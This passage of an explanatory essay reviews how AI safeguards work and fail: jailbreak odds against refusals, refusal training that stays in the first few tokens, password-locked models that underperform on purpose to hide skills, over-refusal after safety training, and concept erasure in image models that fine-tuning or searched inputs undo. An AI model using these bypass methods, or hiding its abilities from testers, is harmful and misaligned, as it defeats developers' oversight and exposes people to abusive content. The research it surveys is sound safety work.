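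Getting a single forbidden picture seems to take much less effort. If each of OpenAI's adversarial prompts had an independent 1.09 percent chance of success, a user would need about 63 of them for an even chance of one such picture, or about 130 at the 0.52 percent that OpenAI reports for sexual prompts. A user could send that many in an afternoon. The real number could be lower for someone who learns from each refusal, or far higher if most prompts fail every time. The user's success also depends on whether the company notices. An account that sets off the classifier 60 times in an afternoon is easy to spot, and OpenAI says it already suspends some accounts for repeated misuse involving biological risks.

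## Models trained to refuse

Filters and classifiers operate outside a model and don't change its weights. Refusal training does change the weights, so it could in principle remove an ability. But most of the evidence suggests that it mainly changes the situations in which the model uses the ability.

### How a model learns to decline

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token. A base model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If someone asks it how to pick a lock, it may continue with instructions, more questions or a page of a crime novel, because all of these follow similar words somewhere in its training text.

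The company then fine-tunes the base model on example conversations. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal that a person or another model has written. Many more pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer, since a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything. For each example, the training program adds up an error over the tokens of the wanted answer:

error = −log p(token 1 | request) − log p(token 2 | request, token 1) − …

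The first token of a refusal adds 3.9 to the error if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the total error.

Training on preferences usually comes next. The chatbot writes several answers to one request, and either a person or another model following written principles chooses the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a later method, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

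All of this training rewards the model for what it writes. A model could score well by losing its knowledge of locks, or by keeping the knowledge and learning to start with an apology. Learning to apologize probably takes a much smaller change to the weights.

### A chatbot in front of an image generator

In many products the user writes to a chatbot, which passes requests for pictures to an image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the chatbot as a "first line of defense" that can refuse to start the generator. If the generator is a separate model, the chatbot's refusal training doesn't change the generator's weights, and the generator can still draw the picture for any other software that calls it.

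In the addendum, OpenAI acknowledged that its generator could imitate some artists' styles when a prompt named the artist. It then added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The refusal was meant to keep users from using this ability, which the model still had.

OpenAI also measured what the chatbot's refusals added to its checks on prompts and finished pictures. The table converts its scores into error rates.

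| Test material | Unsafe results, checks only | Unsafe results, checks and refusals | Permitted requests refused, checks only | Permitted requests refused, checks and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Erotic content among those attacks | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Attacks written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic requests | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

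With outside testers, training the model to refuse prevented about a third of the unsafe results that the checks had missed, but it also more than doubled refusals of permitted requests. On realistic requests, it had little effect on either. The improvement on the erotic test was about three examples out of only 364.

A chatbot can also rewrite a request before passing it to the image generator, which is why ChatGPT's thinking mode made far fewer forbidden pictures than its standard mode in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) suggests that both modes use the same generator. If so, the generator could draw the forbidden pictures in either mode but received fewer requests for them in thinking mode.

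Companies can loosen refusals as well as add them. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, described a shift away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o. ChatGPT began to draw adult public figures, which OpenAI had tried to prevent altogether in its DALL·E models.

### A thin layer over an intact skill

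By 2024, researchers had good evidence that fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the underlying skill intact. The models in those experiments are now old, and many were tiny.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning might delete an unwanted ability, strengthen another one that the model uses instead, or add a small transformation on top, which they called a "wrapper". They looked for wrappers in small networks whose skills they had chosen.

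Researchers trained a network to count how often a letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the new letter always occurred exactly once more than the old one, so the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding one. After fine-tuning, it stopped reporting the old count. But when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the old skill returned and the new one got worse, as one would expect if those neurons were a wrapper around the old skill. This happened when fine-tuning changed the weights in small steps, as is common. Larger steps could disturb the original skill more.

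The same team trained language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them in six ways to leave the twists out. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. At the start of the test, only two of the six treated models wrote twists as rarely as the control, in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, those two reached 44 and 56 percent, and the control reached 31 percent. The control needed 300 steps to reach 44 percent and 3,000 to reach 81 percent. One of the treated models reached each level in a tenth as many steps.

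That is a relearning ratio of about 0.1, so the training had hidden the skill. The ratio is rough because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 16 stories. But the treated models' prediction error also fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

Fine-tuning weakened the refusals of commercial chatbots even when nobody was trying to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Meta's Llama-2. Deliberate attempts to remove the refusals worked much better, and one cost less than 20 cents. Mixing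 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to 19.7 percent, still well above the original 5.5 percent.

The Alpaca result is more informative about the weights. Harmless examples can't have taught the models how to answer dozens of harmful requests, so the models must already have had that ability, and the extra training only weakened their tendency to refuse.

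Later work located much of that habit in the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2's chat model, which began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started each answer from the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, because its training text contained enough polite refusals for it to continue such a sentence in the usual way.

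Qi and colleagues also compared the two versions' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When an answer had already begun without a refusal, the chat model's rate of harmful content rose from near zero to more than half.

A model can be safe in ordinary use even if training has only made it less likely to begin a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009, but the model is still as likely as before to continue a harmful answer that has begun.

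Training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the start. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a penalty for what would follow one.

### Models with a password

In all these experiments, the further training may have taught the skill again instead of uncovering it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills that they knew were there. They trained models to do a task well when the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, a model therefore gave a poor answer instead of a refusal, and a tester might conclude that it lacked the skill.

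The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when those had different passwords.

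Recovery was harder without good examples. Rewarding the models for correct answers restored most of the coding skill but worked poorly for mathematics, because the locked model solved so few problems that there was hardly anything to reward.

The team had locked these models by fine-tuning, so the easy recovery might have been another sign that fine-tuning is superficial. To test this, they also trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to bring out than one hidden for some other reason. In their main experiments, they had also trained the models to be especially good at the task before locking them.

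### Training refusals to go deeper

If a refusal is weak because it depends on the first few words, a company can also train the model to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2 on them along with ordinary conversations. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the original chat model continued it harmfully 42.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for the retrained model. With 40 harmful tokens, the rates were 57.0 and 4.5 percent. The retraining lowered the model's helpfulness score only slightly.

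Retraining protected less consistently against other attacks. The success rate of one automated method halved on one set of requests, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent, and fell by more on another. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the retrained model's refusals.

The team had more success against such fine-tuning when they restricted the procedure so that it could barely alter the first five tokens of an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, but the restricted procedure raised it only to 4.6 percent. A company can impose the restricted procedure on customers who fine-tune a model on its servers, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights.

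More recent methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages. This suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that chatbots often have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. When the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn was inserted into the middle of an answer, the model's internal numbers at that point distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer grew longer. The numbers at the answer's own words distinguished them much less clearly. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when it has internal information that the answer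 is harmful, because its training tied refusal to the start of a turn.

OpenAI has moved away from training its models to make a yes-or-no decision about each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards help that stays within safety limits, including indirect help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. This approach may suit chemistry questions, where a general answer can be safe even when a detailed one would be dangerous. It's less obviously useful for requests to undress someone in an image, because a partial result can still humiliate that person.

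The newest figures from a leading company are OpenAI's, from September 2026. OpenAI says that new training methods made GPT-6 Astra refuse 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the failures by about four fifths. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusal, though, eight attempts would be enough for an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also runs classifiers as a second layer of defense.

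### Reasoning about the policy first

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can weigh a request against a policy. In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, developers give a capable reasoning model harmful and harmless requests together with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. The developers filter these examples for quality, remove the policy text, and fine-tune a model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning often follows.

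Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used this method on small models with up to 14 billion weights and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on the first try got a safe one more than half the time. The models had learned to reason about safety, but whether they answered safely still depended partly on chance.

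When the trained model gave unsafe answers, its internal state was also closer to the base model's. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the two models' internal states at the end of each of the eight answers and picked the answer for which they were least similar. This cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three tests, and by 22 to 48 percent for models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model and survives the training. The similarity doesn't prove where the behaviour came from, but the result is what one would expect if training had added a new habit without removing the old one.

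It's also unclear how much the reasoning contributes to the decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open-weight reasoning models, using the model's internal numbers at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier correctly identified the refused one 84 to 95 percent of the time.

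Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model finish its response several times from that point. The responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The researchers measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, about what a consistent 95-to-5 split would give. The written reasoning sometimes switched from favouring a refusal to favouring an answer, or back, but in about 74 percent of these cases the outcome was already nearly certain.

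An early decision can be reasonable, since some requests are plainly harmful or harmless. But turning reasoning on didn't help any of the four models better balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Three complied more often with both kinds of request, and the fourth refused more of both. Methods for making the models deliberate more mostly made them refuse more.

Other tests of open models found the same side effect. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one model refused 1.6 percent of harmless requests before safety training and 36.4 or 41.2 percent after it, depending on the kind of training. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to reason about a policy that still refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

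*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tries to correct this by pairing harmful training requests with similar ones whose purpose is harmless, so that the wording alone doesn't reveal which to refuse. The distinction is even harder to make in image editing, because permitted and forbidden requests are about the same subject. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that existing training methods for reasoning models address broad categories of harm, and treats distinguishing between requests within one topic as a different problem.

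### What a refusing model can take into account

A user might tell a chatbot that a colleague would be mortified to see herself in a bikini, then ten messages later upload her photo and ask for a "beach version". A filter that checks only the last request would miss the evidence of harm in the earlier message. The chatbot already processes the whole conversation before every reply, so it can use that message without extra computation. A separate classifier can also process the whole conversation, but the company has to run another large model to interpret it as well as the chatbot does.

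Training a model to refuse also avoids one weakness of prompt filters. The proof by Ball and colleagues that some harmful prompts will always get past a filter assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. That assumption doesn't hold when the model itself judges the request. The model can still misjudge a request, or recognise the harm and comply anyway.

A trained refusal can also depend on the user. OpenAI says it trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. A chatbot can also explain its decision or suggest something else, which a filter that returns an error message can't. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's internal state so that the model still refuses but offers a constructive alternative.

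Models don't always use context well, however. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* put harmful aims in long documents. The two safety-trained versions of its test model refused every time when the document stated the aim outright, but less reliably when they had to work it out from scattered pieces. Simple requests are the easiest for both refusing models and filters to catch.

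### "Will not" and "cannot"

Chatbots often decline with words such as "I cannot". Nearly all of Llama-2's answers to harmful requests began with either that phrase or one other. Models learn to open with this phrase, and it is not reliable evidence of what they can do. In the Guardian's headscarf test, Claude replied that it would refuse the edit, but it had no image editor, which a user could not have known from the refusal alone.

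A refusal is weak evidence that a model can't do something, because a model trained to refuse gives the same reply even when it can. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a tester if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one.

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model *will not* do something, because it's one random sample from the answers the model might give to one wording of a request after one particular conversation. Pathmanathan and Huang's models gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. Testers may not know whether they got a refusal. When Grok failed to produce a picture for the Reuters reporters, they rarely got an explanation.

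Developers who need to know what a model can do therefore don't treat a refusal as evidence that it lacks the ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous abilities. The resulting score is an upper limit on the model's ability, because the model might have answered some of those questions incorrectly if it hadn't refused.

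## Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure and unlearning change a model's weights, which filters and output classifiers do not, so that the model should fail to produce the content whatever the user types and whatever software surrounds it. Refusal training also changes the weights, but it trains the model to decline requests, while erasure is meant to remove its ability to produce the pictures or facts. If erasure worked completely, a company could publish its model's weights without worrying that users would switch off a safety checker.

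Most of the research on images uses early versions of Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download and alter them. These models produce much worse images than current commercial systems, so the exact rates below may not apply to those systems. The methods and tests apply more generally.

### Steering a model away from a word

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs no pictures of the unwanted concept, only its name, because the original model's own knowledge of the concept supplies the training signal. The altered model, when it receives the concept's name, learns to predict

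ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

As before, ε is the original model's noise prediction, x is the noisy picture and t is the step. The text c names the concept, such as "nudity", and ε(x, t) is the prediction for an empty prompt. The engineer chooses η (eta), a number that sets the strength of the erasure. Training goes like this:

1. The engineer makes two copies of the model and freezes one of them.
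2. The other copy starts to draw the concept and stops partway, which gives x.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, once with the text c and once with an empty prompt.
4. The program takes the difference between the two predictions. This is what the word contributes to the picture at that step.
5. The program subtracts η times the difference from the empty-prompt prediction, then adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction for c comes closer to the result.

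Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 updates. Suppose that for one pixel the frozen copy predicts 0.5 with the word "nudity" and 0.3 with an empty prompt. The difference is 0.2, so the target is 0.1 if η is 1 and −0.3 if η is 3. Both targets are below the empty-prompt prediction, while the prediction for "nudity" is above it, so naming the concept pushes the picture away from that concept.

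The formula comes from the rule that the altered model should divide the original probability of each picture x by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is the original model's estimate of the probability that the picture shows the concept c. When η is 1, the probability of a picture with P(c | x) = 0.9 falls by a factor of 90 relative to that of a picture with P(c | x) = 0.01.

The training target covers only what the model predicts when it receives c. It doesn't directly prevent the model from drawing the concept in response to other input, so the choice of which weights to train matters a lot. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Another, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which shape the picture whether or not the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for the style of a named artist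 and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in pictures when the prompt doesn't mention it.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested its erasure method, ESD-u, on 4,703 prompts from a standard test for inappropriate images. A nudity detector counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from the original model and 134 from the altered one, a drop of 83 percent.

Erasing one concept also damaged others. In a test that erased ten kinds of object, one per model, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average. For the nine objects that each model was supposed to keep, it fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Results varied widely by object. Erasing the French horn cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. Erasing churches mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 percent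 of the pictures. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

*All but One* (2023) also reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. It finds that a related method, which replaces the concept with a broader one, such as "dog" for a particular breed, also changes nearby concepts.

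Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not get round their erasure even if they had the weights. Later tests have contradicted this.

### Rewriting the link between words and pictures

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) compute the new weights in a single calculation that takes less than a minute.

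Stable Diffusion first turns the words of a prompt into embeddings. In each cross-attention layer, two tables of weights then multiply the embedding c of a word. One product, the key, determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes there. UCE replaces only these tables. For each one, it looks for the new table W that makes this sum as small as possible:

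Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and the second over the concepts to preserve. W_old is the original table, and vᵢ is the output the engineer wants instead of the old one. For an artist's name, vᵢ can be the old table's output for "art". For nudity, it is the old table's output for an empty prompt. The new table should thus produce the substitute output for each erased word and leave the output for each preserved word unchanged.

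This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix. As *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes, the calculation uses only the embeddings, so the engineer needs no pictures or repeated training steps.

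A small invented example shows where the side effects come from. Suppose the old table is the row (5, 2) and the erased word has the embedding (1, 0), so its output is 5. The engineer wants to change that output to 1 without changing the output of a protected word, which has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the output 4.6. The only table that meets both conditions is (1, 5). A third word, which the engineer didn't think to protect, has the embedding (0, 1). The edit changes its output from 2 to 5, and so changes its meaning, because its embedding overlaps with the protected word's.

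Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room, but enough erasures still use it up. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while protecting the rest. They scored quality by how much the generated pictures differed statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The score was 14.5 for the original model and 15.1 after 100 erasures, but 72.4 after 500. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that such one-step methods vary in how well they spare unrelated features. It also describes a hybrid, MACE, which can erase up to 100 concepts at once but needs a separate small training run for each. MACE depends on the diffusion process, so it can't be used on models that build pictures token by token, such as xAI's Aurora.

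UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, so other layers that help draw bodies stay the same. In this respect, it is similar to a prompt filter stored in the weights. After the edit, the word "nudity" has roughly the effect of an empty prompt, but the model may still be able to draw a nude if something other than that word leads it to do so.

### Disrupting a language model's internal numbers

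For language models, a widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe and test it. A language model passes a text through a series of layers, and each layer hands a list of numbers, its activations, on to the next. RMU uses two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject and one about everything else. It retrains some of the layers to minimise

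total error = forgetting error + α × retention error

The forgetting error falls as the activations for hazardous text move away from their normal values, and the retention error grows if the activations for ordinary text change. A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the unlearning. If the training succeeds, hazardous subjects produce activations that the later layers can't use, so the model answers questions about those subjects badly.

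Like UCE, RMU breaks a connection between a question and the knowledge stored in the model, and that knowledge may remain in layers that RMU didn't change. Deeb and Roger cite evidence that it does. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of an RMU model recovered the unlearned facts poorly, yet jailbreaks could still extract some of them. Failing to find a fact in the activations therefore doesn't show that it is gone from the weights.

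### What came back in image models

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found that specially chosen inputs could bring back erased concepts, so the erasure methods seemed to act like input filters.

With the same prompt, a diffusion model's starting noise determines the picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took existing pictures of six erased concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style, and worked out which starting noise would make each altered model reproduce each picture. They tested nine erasure methods, though not every method on every concept.

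Every method failed the test. On average, the models reproduced the pictures with a quality of at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percent of the full brightness range. The starting noise was also not very unusual. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured its distance from ordinary random noise and divided that by the same distance for pictures of unrelated subjects. A ratio of 1 means the erased concept is no farther from ordinary noise than unrelated subjects are, and they illustrate successful forgetting with a ratio of 43. The highest ratio they measured was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD.

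This is weaker evidence of a capability than it may seem, because the tester has to supply the finished picture, so much of the content may come from the tester. Rusanovsky and colleagues also tried a church picture cut into small squares and shuffled, which no model needs to have learned. The model reproduced it too, though much less accurately, at 15 decibels, and from less likely noise. The result therefore depends partly on how familiar a picture is to the model, but a good reproduction doesn't prove that the model could have composed the picture.

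Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence. Liu and Zhang tested whether ten kinds of object returned after erasure with ESD and UCE. They fine-tuned each altered model in two ways and used a classifier to check whether its pictures showed the object.

| | Original model | After erasure | After first kind of fine-tuning | After second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

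ESD seemed to erase objects almost perfectly before the fine-tuning, but they came back completely under one of the treatments. UCE erased less to begin with. These are averages, and individual objects varied widely. After UCE, the French horn returned to 99.3 percent under the first treatment, while the tench, a kind of fish, returned to only 4.5 percent. Five artists' styles also returned under both treatments.

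These results strongly suggest that the erasure had only hidden the objects, but there was no comparison model from which to calculate a relearning ratio. The fine-tuning also targeted the erased object, so some of the recovery could in principle be new learning.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning on images unrelated to the erased concept. They erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then trained each altered model for 200 steps to draw a particular dog from four photographs, as an ordinary user might. Afterwards they tested each model for the erased concept again.

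With ESD, the share of prompts that produced a gun rose from 2 to 24 percent. With UCE, the share that produced nudity rose from 28 to 54 percent, and with an older method called Forget-Me-Not it rose from 52 to 83 percent. Training on four pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns or naked people, so the models must have kept these abilities. Similarly, the chess models recovered an unlearned skill during training that included no examples of it. By the yardstick, these concepts were obscured, since bringing them back took no examples of them.

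The concepts didn't always return, though. Van Gogh's style stayed at 2 percent after UCE, and another way of teaching the model the dog lowered ESD's nudity rate from 44 to 34 percent. Most of the published rates for guns and Van Gogh are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so small differences mean little. The nudity rates are inflated because the detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures. This affects the rates more than the changes in them, because the same detector checked the pictures before and after.

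### Facts that nobody taught again

Deeb and Roger built the same safeguard into a test for language models. Under their strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the mutual information between the resulting weights and the answer is zero. For example, if a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights should give no clue whether it had originally learned 1948 or 1949.

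Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so they use an approximation. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. The 628 can't teach the model the 157, but if unlearning merely made the model suppress facts of this kind, retraining on some of them may lift the suppression from the rest. The result is a ratio:

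recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They mainly used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Besides RMU, they tested gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted facts less well while keeping up its training on others, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5 percent. For facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

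The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing contributed to both accuracies. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent. Guessing alone would give 25 percent, so the unlearned model would still have recovered about four fifths of what the original knew beyond guessing.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented birth years and then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that testing an unlearning method on facts taught this way can make it look more robust than it is on facts from the original training. This matters because when a company finds its model producing something harmful, the model has normally learned it in the original training.

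One criticism of ordinary relearning tests is that they lack a reliable baseline, so it is unclear whether 50 steps of retraining is few or many. A comparison model trained without the facts solves this, but making one for a model the size of Llama 3 would mean repeating the whole original training. The test with separate facts needs no comparison model, and its result is consistent with the low relearning ratio of the small Wikipedia models.

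### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that erasure methods keep a concept out of a model's pictures. In guidance-based avoidance, the model responds differently to the prompt, so generation moves away from the concept, but the model may still contain the information needed to draw it. In destruction-based removal, generation still moves towards the concept, but the model can no longer draw it well and produces something similar. When a user asks for a golf ball, a model that avoids the concept might draw all sorts of things, while a model whose ability to draw golf balls is damaged might keep drawing the same other round object.

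Ordinary prompts can't show whether a diffusion model has lost a concept or can still draw it. The model produces a coherent picture even from random letters, so it could respond to the concept's name with a coherent picture of something else in either case. Lu and colleagues therefore tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles in several ways. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. For the third column, a program searched for an input that would bring the concept back. For the fourth, the original model did the first 10 of the 50 drawing steps. The last column gives the share of recognisable pictures for concepts the model was supposed to keep.

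| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Picture begun by original model | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

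RECE is a one-step method like UCE, but it repeats its edit to remove what the first edit missed. STEREO searches for inputs that make the model generate the concept again, then trains the model to resist them. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw more of the concept, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting pictures of the concept.

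All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts. With the searched inputs, the concepts UCE erased return almost to the unedited model's level of about 78 percent, while those erased by gradient ascent hardly return. But the methods that held up best also damaged the model most, and the seven rank in nearly the same order by how far the erased concept returned as by how well they preserved everything else. The results for ESD-x and ESD-u are consistent with their designs. ESD-u changes layers that contribute more to drawing the image, and its erased concepts return about half as much as ESD-x's.

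General damage to the model could explain only a small part of the low recovery. A badly damaged model would draw every concept less well, but after gradient ascent other concepts were still recognisable in 52.2 percent of pictures, two thirds of the original level, while the erased ones stayed below 4 percent in these tests.

Lu and colleagues warn that the two mechanisms cannot be cleanly separated. Models altered with the task-vector method resisted inputs found by search but could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably. STEREO did well except when it was given a picture that the original model had partly generated. A method can pass one test and fail another, so a tester who uses only one may wrongly conclude that the concept is gone.

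None of these tests checks whether retraining brings the concept back, so even gradient ascent's low scores don't show that it removed the concept. The language-model results are a reason for caution, because Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with an added term to protect other knowledge. But they allowed it to do very little damage, whereas gradient ascent in the image test reduced the model's accuracy on other concepts by a third. Unlearning may destroy the targeted knowledge only when it's strong enough to seriously damage other knowledge.

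If a company tried to erase its model's ability to undress people, it would probably also damage the nearest concepts, including swimwear, medical drawings and bodies in general. Researchers haven't agreed on what the right result would be. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also weaken the related style of Edvard Munch, and conclude that current methods can't control this. They tested only objects and styles, leaving actions, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence for future work. Undressing somebody is an action performed on a picture, so success at erasing objects such as golf balls is weak evidence that this ability can be erased.

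### Making an erasure last

Researchers have responded to these failures by describing the concept more completely, by training the model to withstand later changes, and by moving its permitted behaviour into a new network.

A single word doesn't cover a whole concept, since prompts for "pistol" or "revolver" also produce guns. Co-Erasing, a method from 2025, therefore uses pictures of the unwanted concept as well as its name. TICoE, which Li and Xiong's team published in 2026, blends several descriptions of the concept into one embedding and adds information from pictures. Both methods aim to define the concept more precisely, so that erasure removes more of it and less of everything else.

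Receler, from 2024, adds small components called "lightweight erasers" to the denoising network. Liu and Zhang group it with other methods that alter this network directly, which can suppress a concept more faithfully but often reduce quality or efficiency. If the original weights stay in the file beside the added components, the concept is still there in full, and someone who holds the weights may only have to remove those components to recover it. By the yardstick, such an erasure would be obscured by design, even if it works well against people who can only enter prompts.

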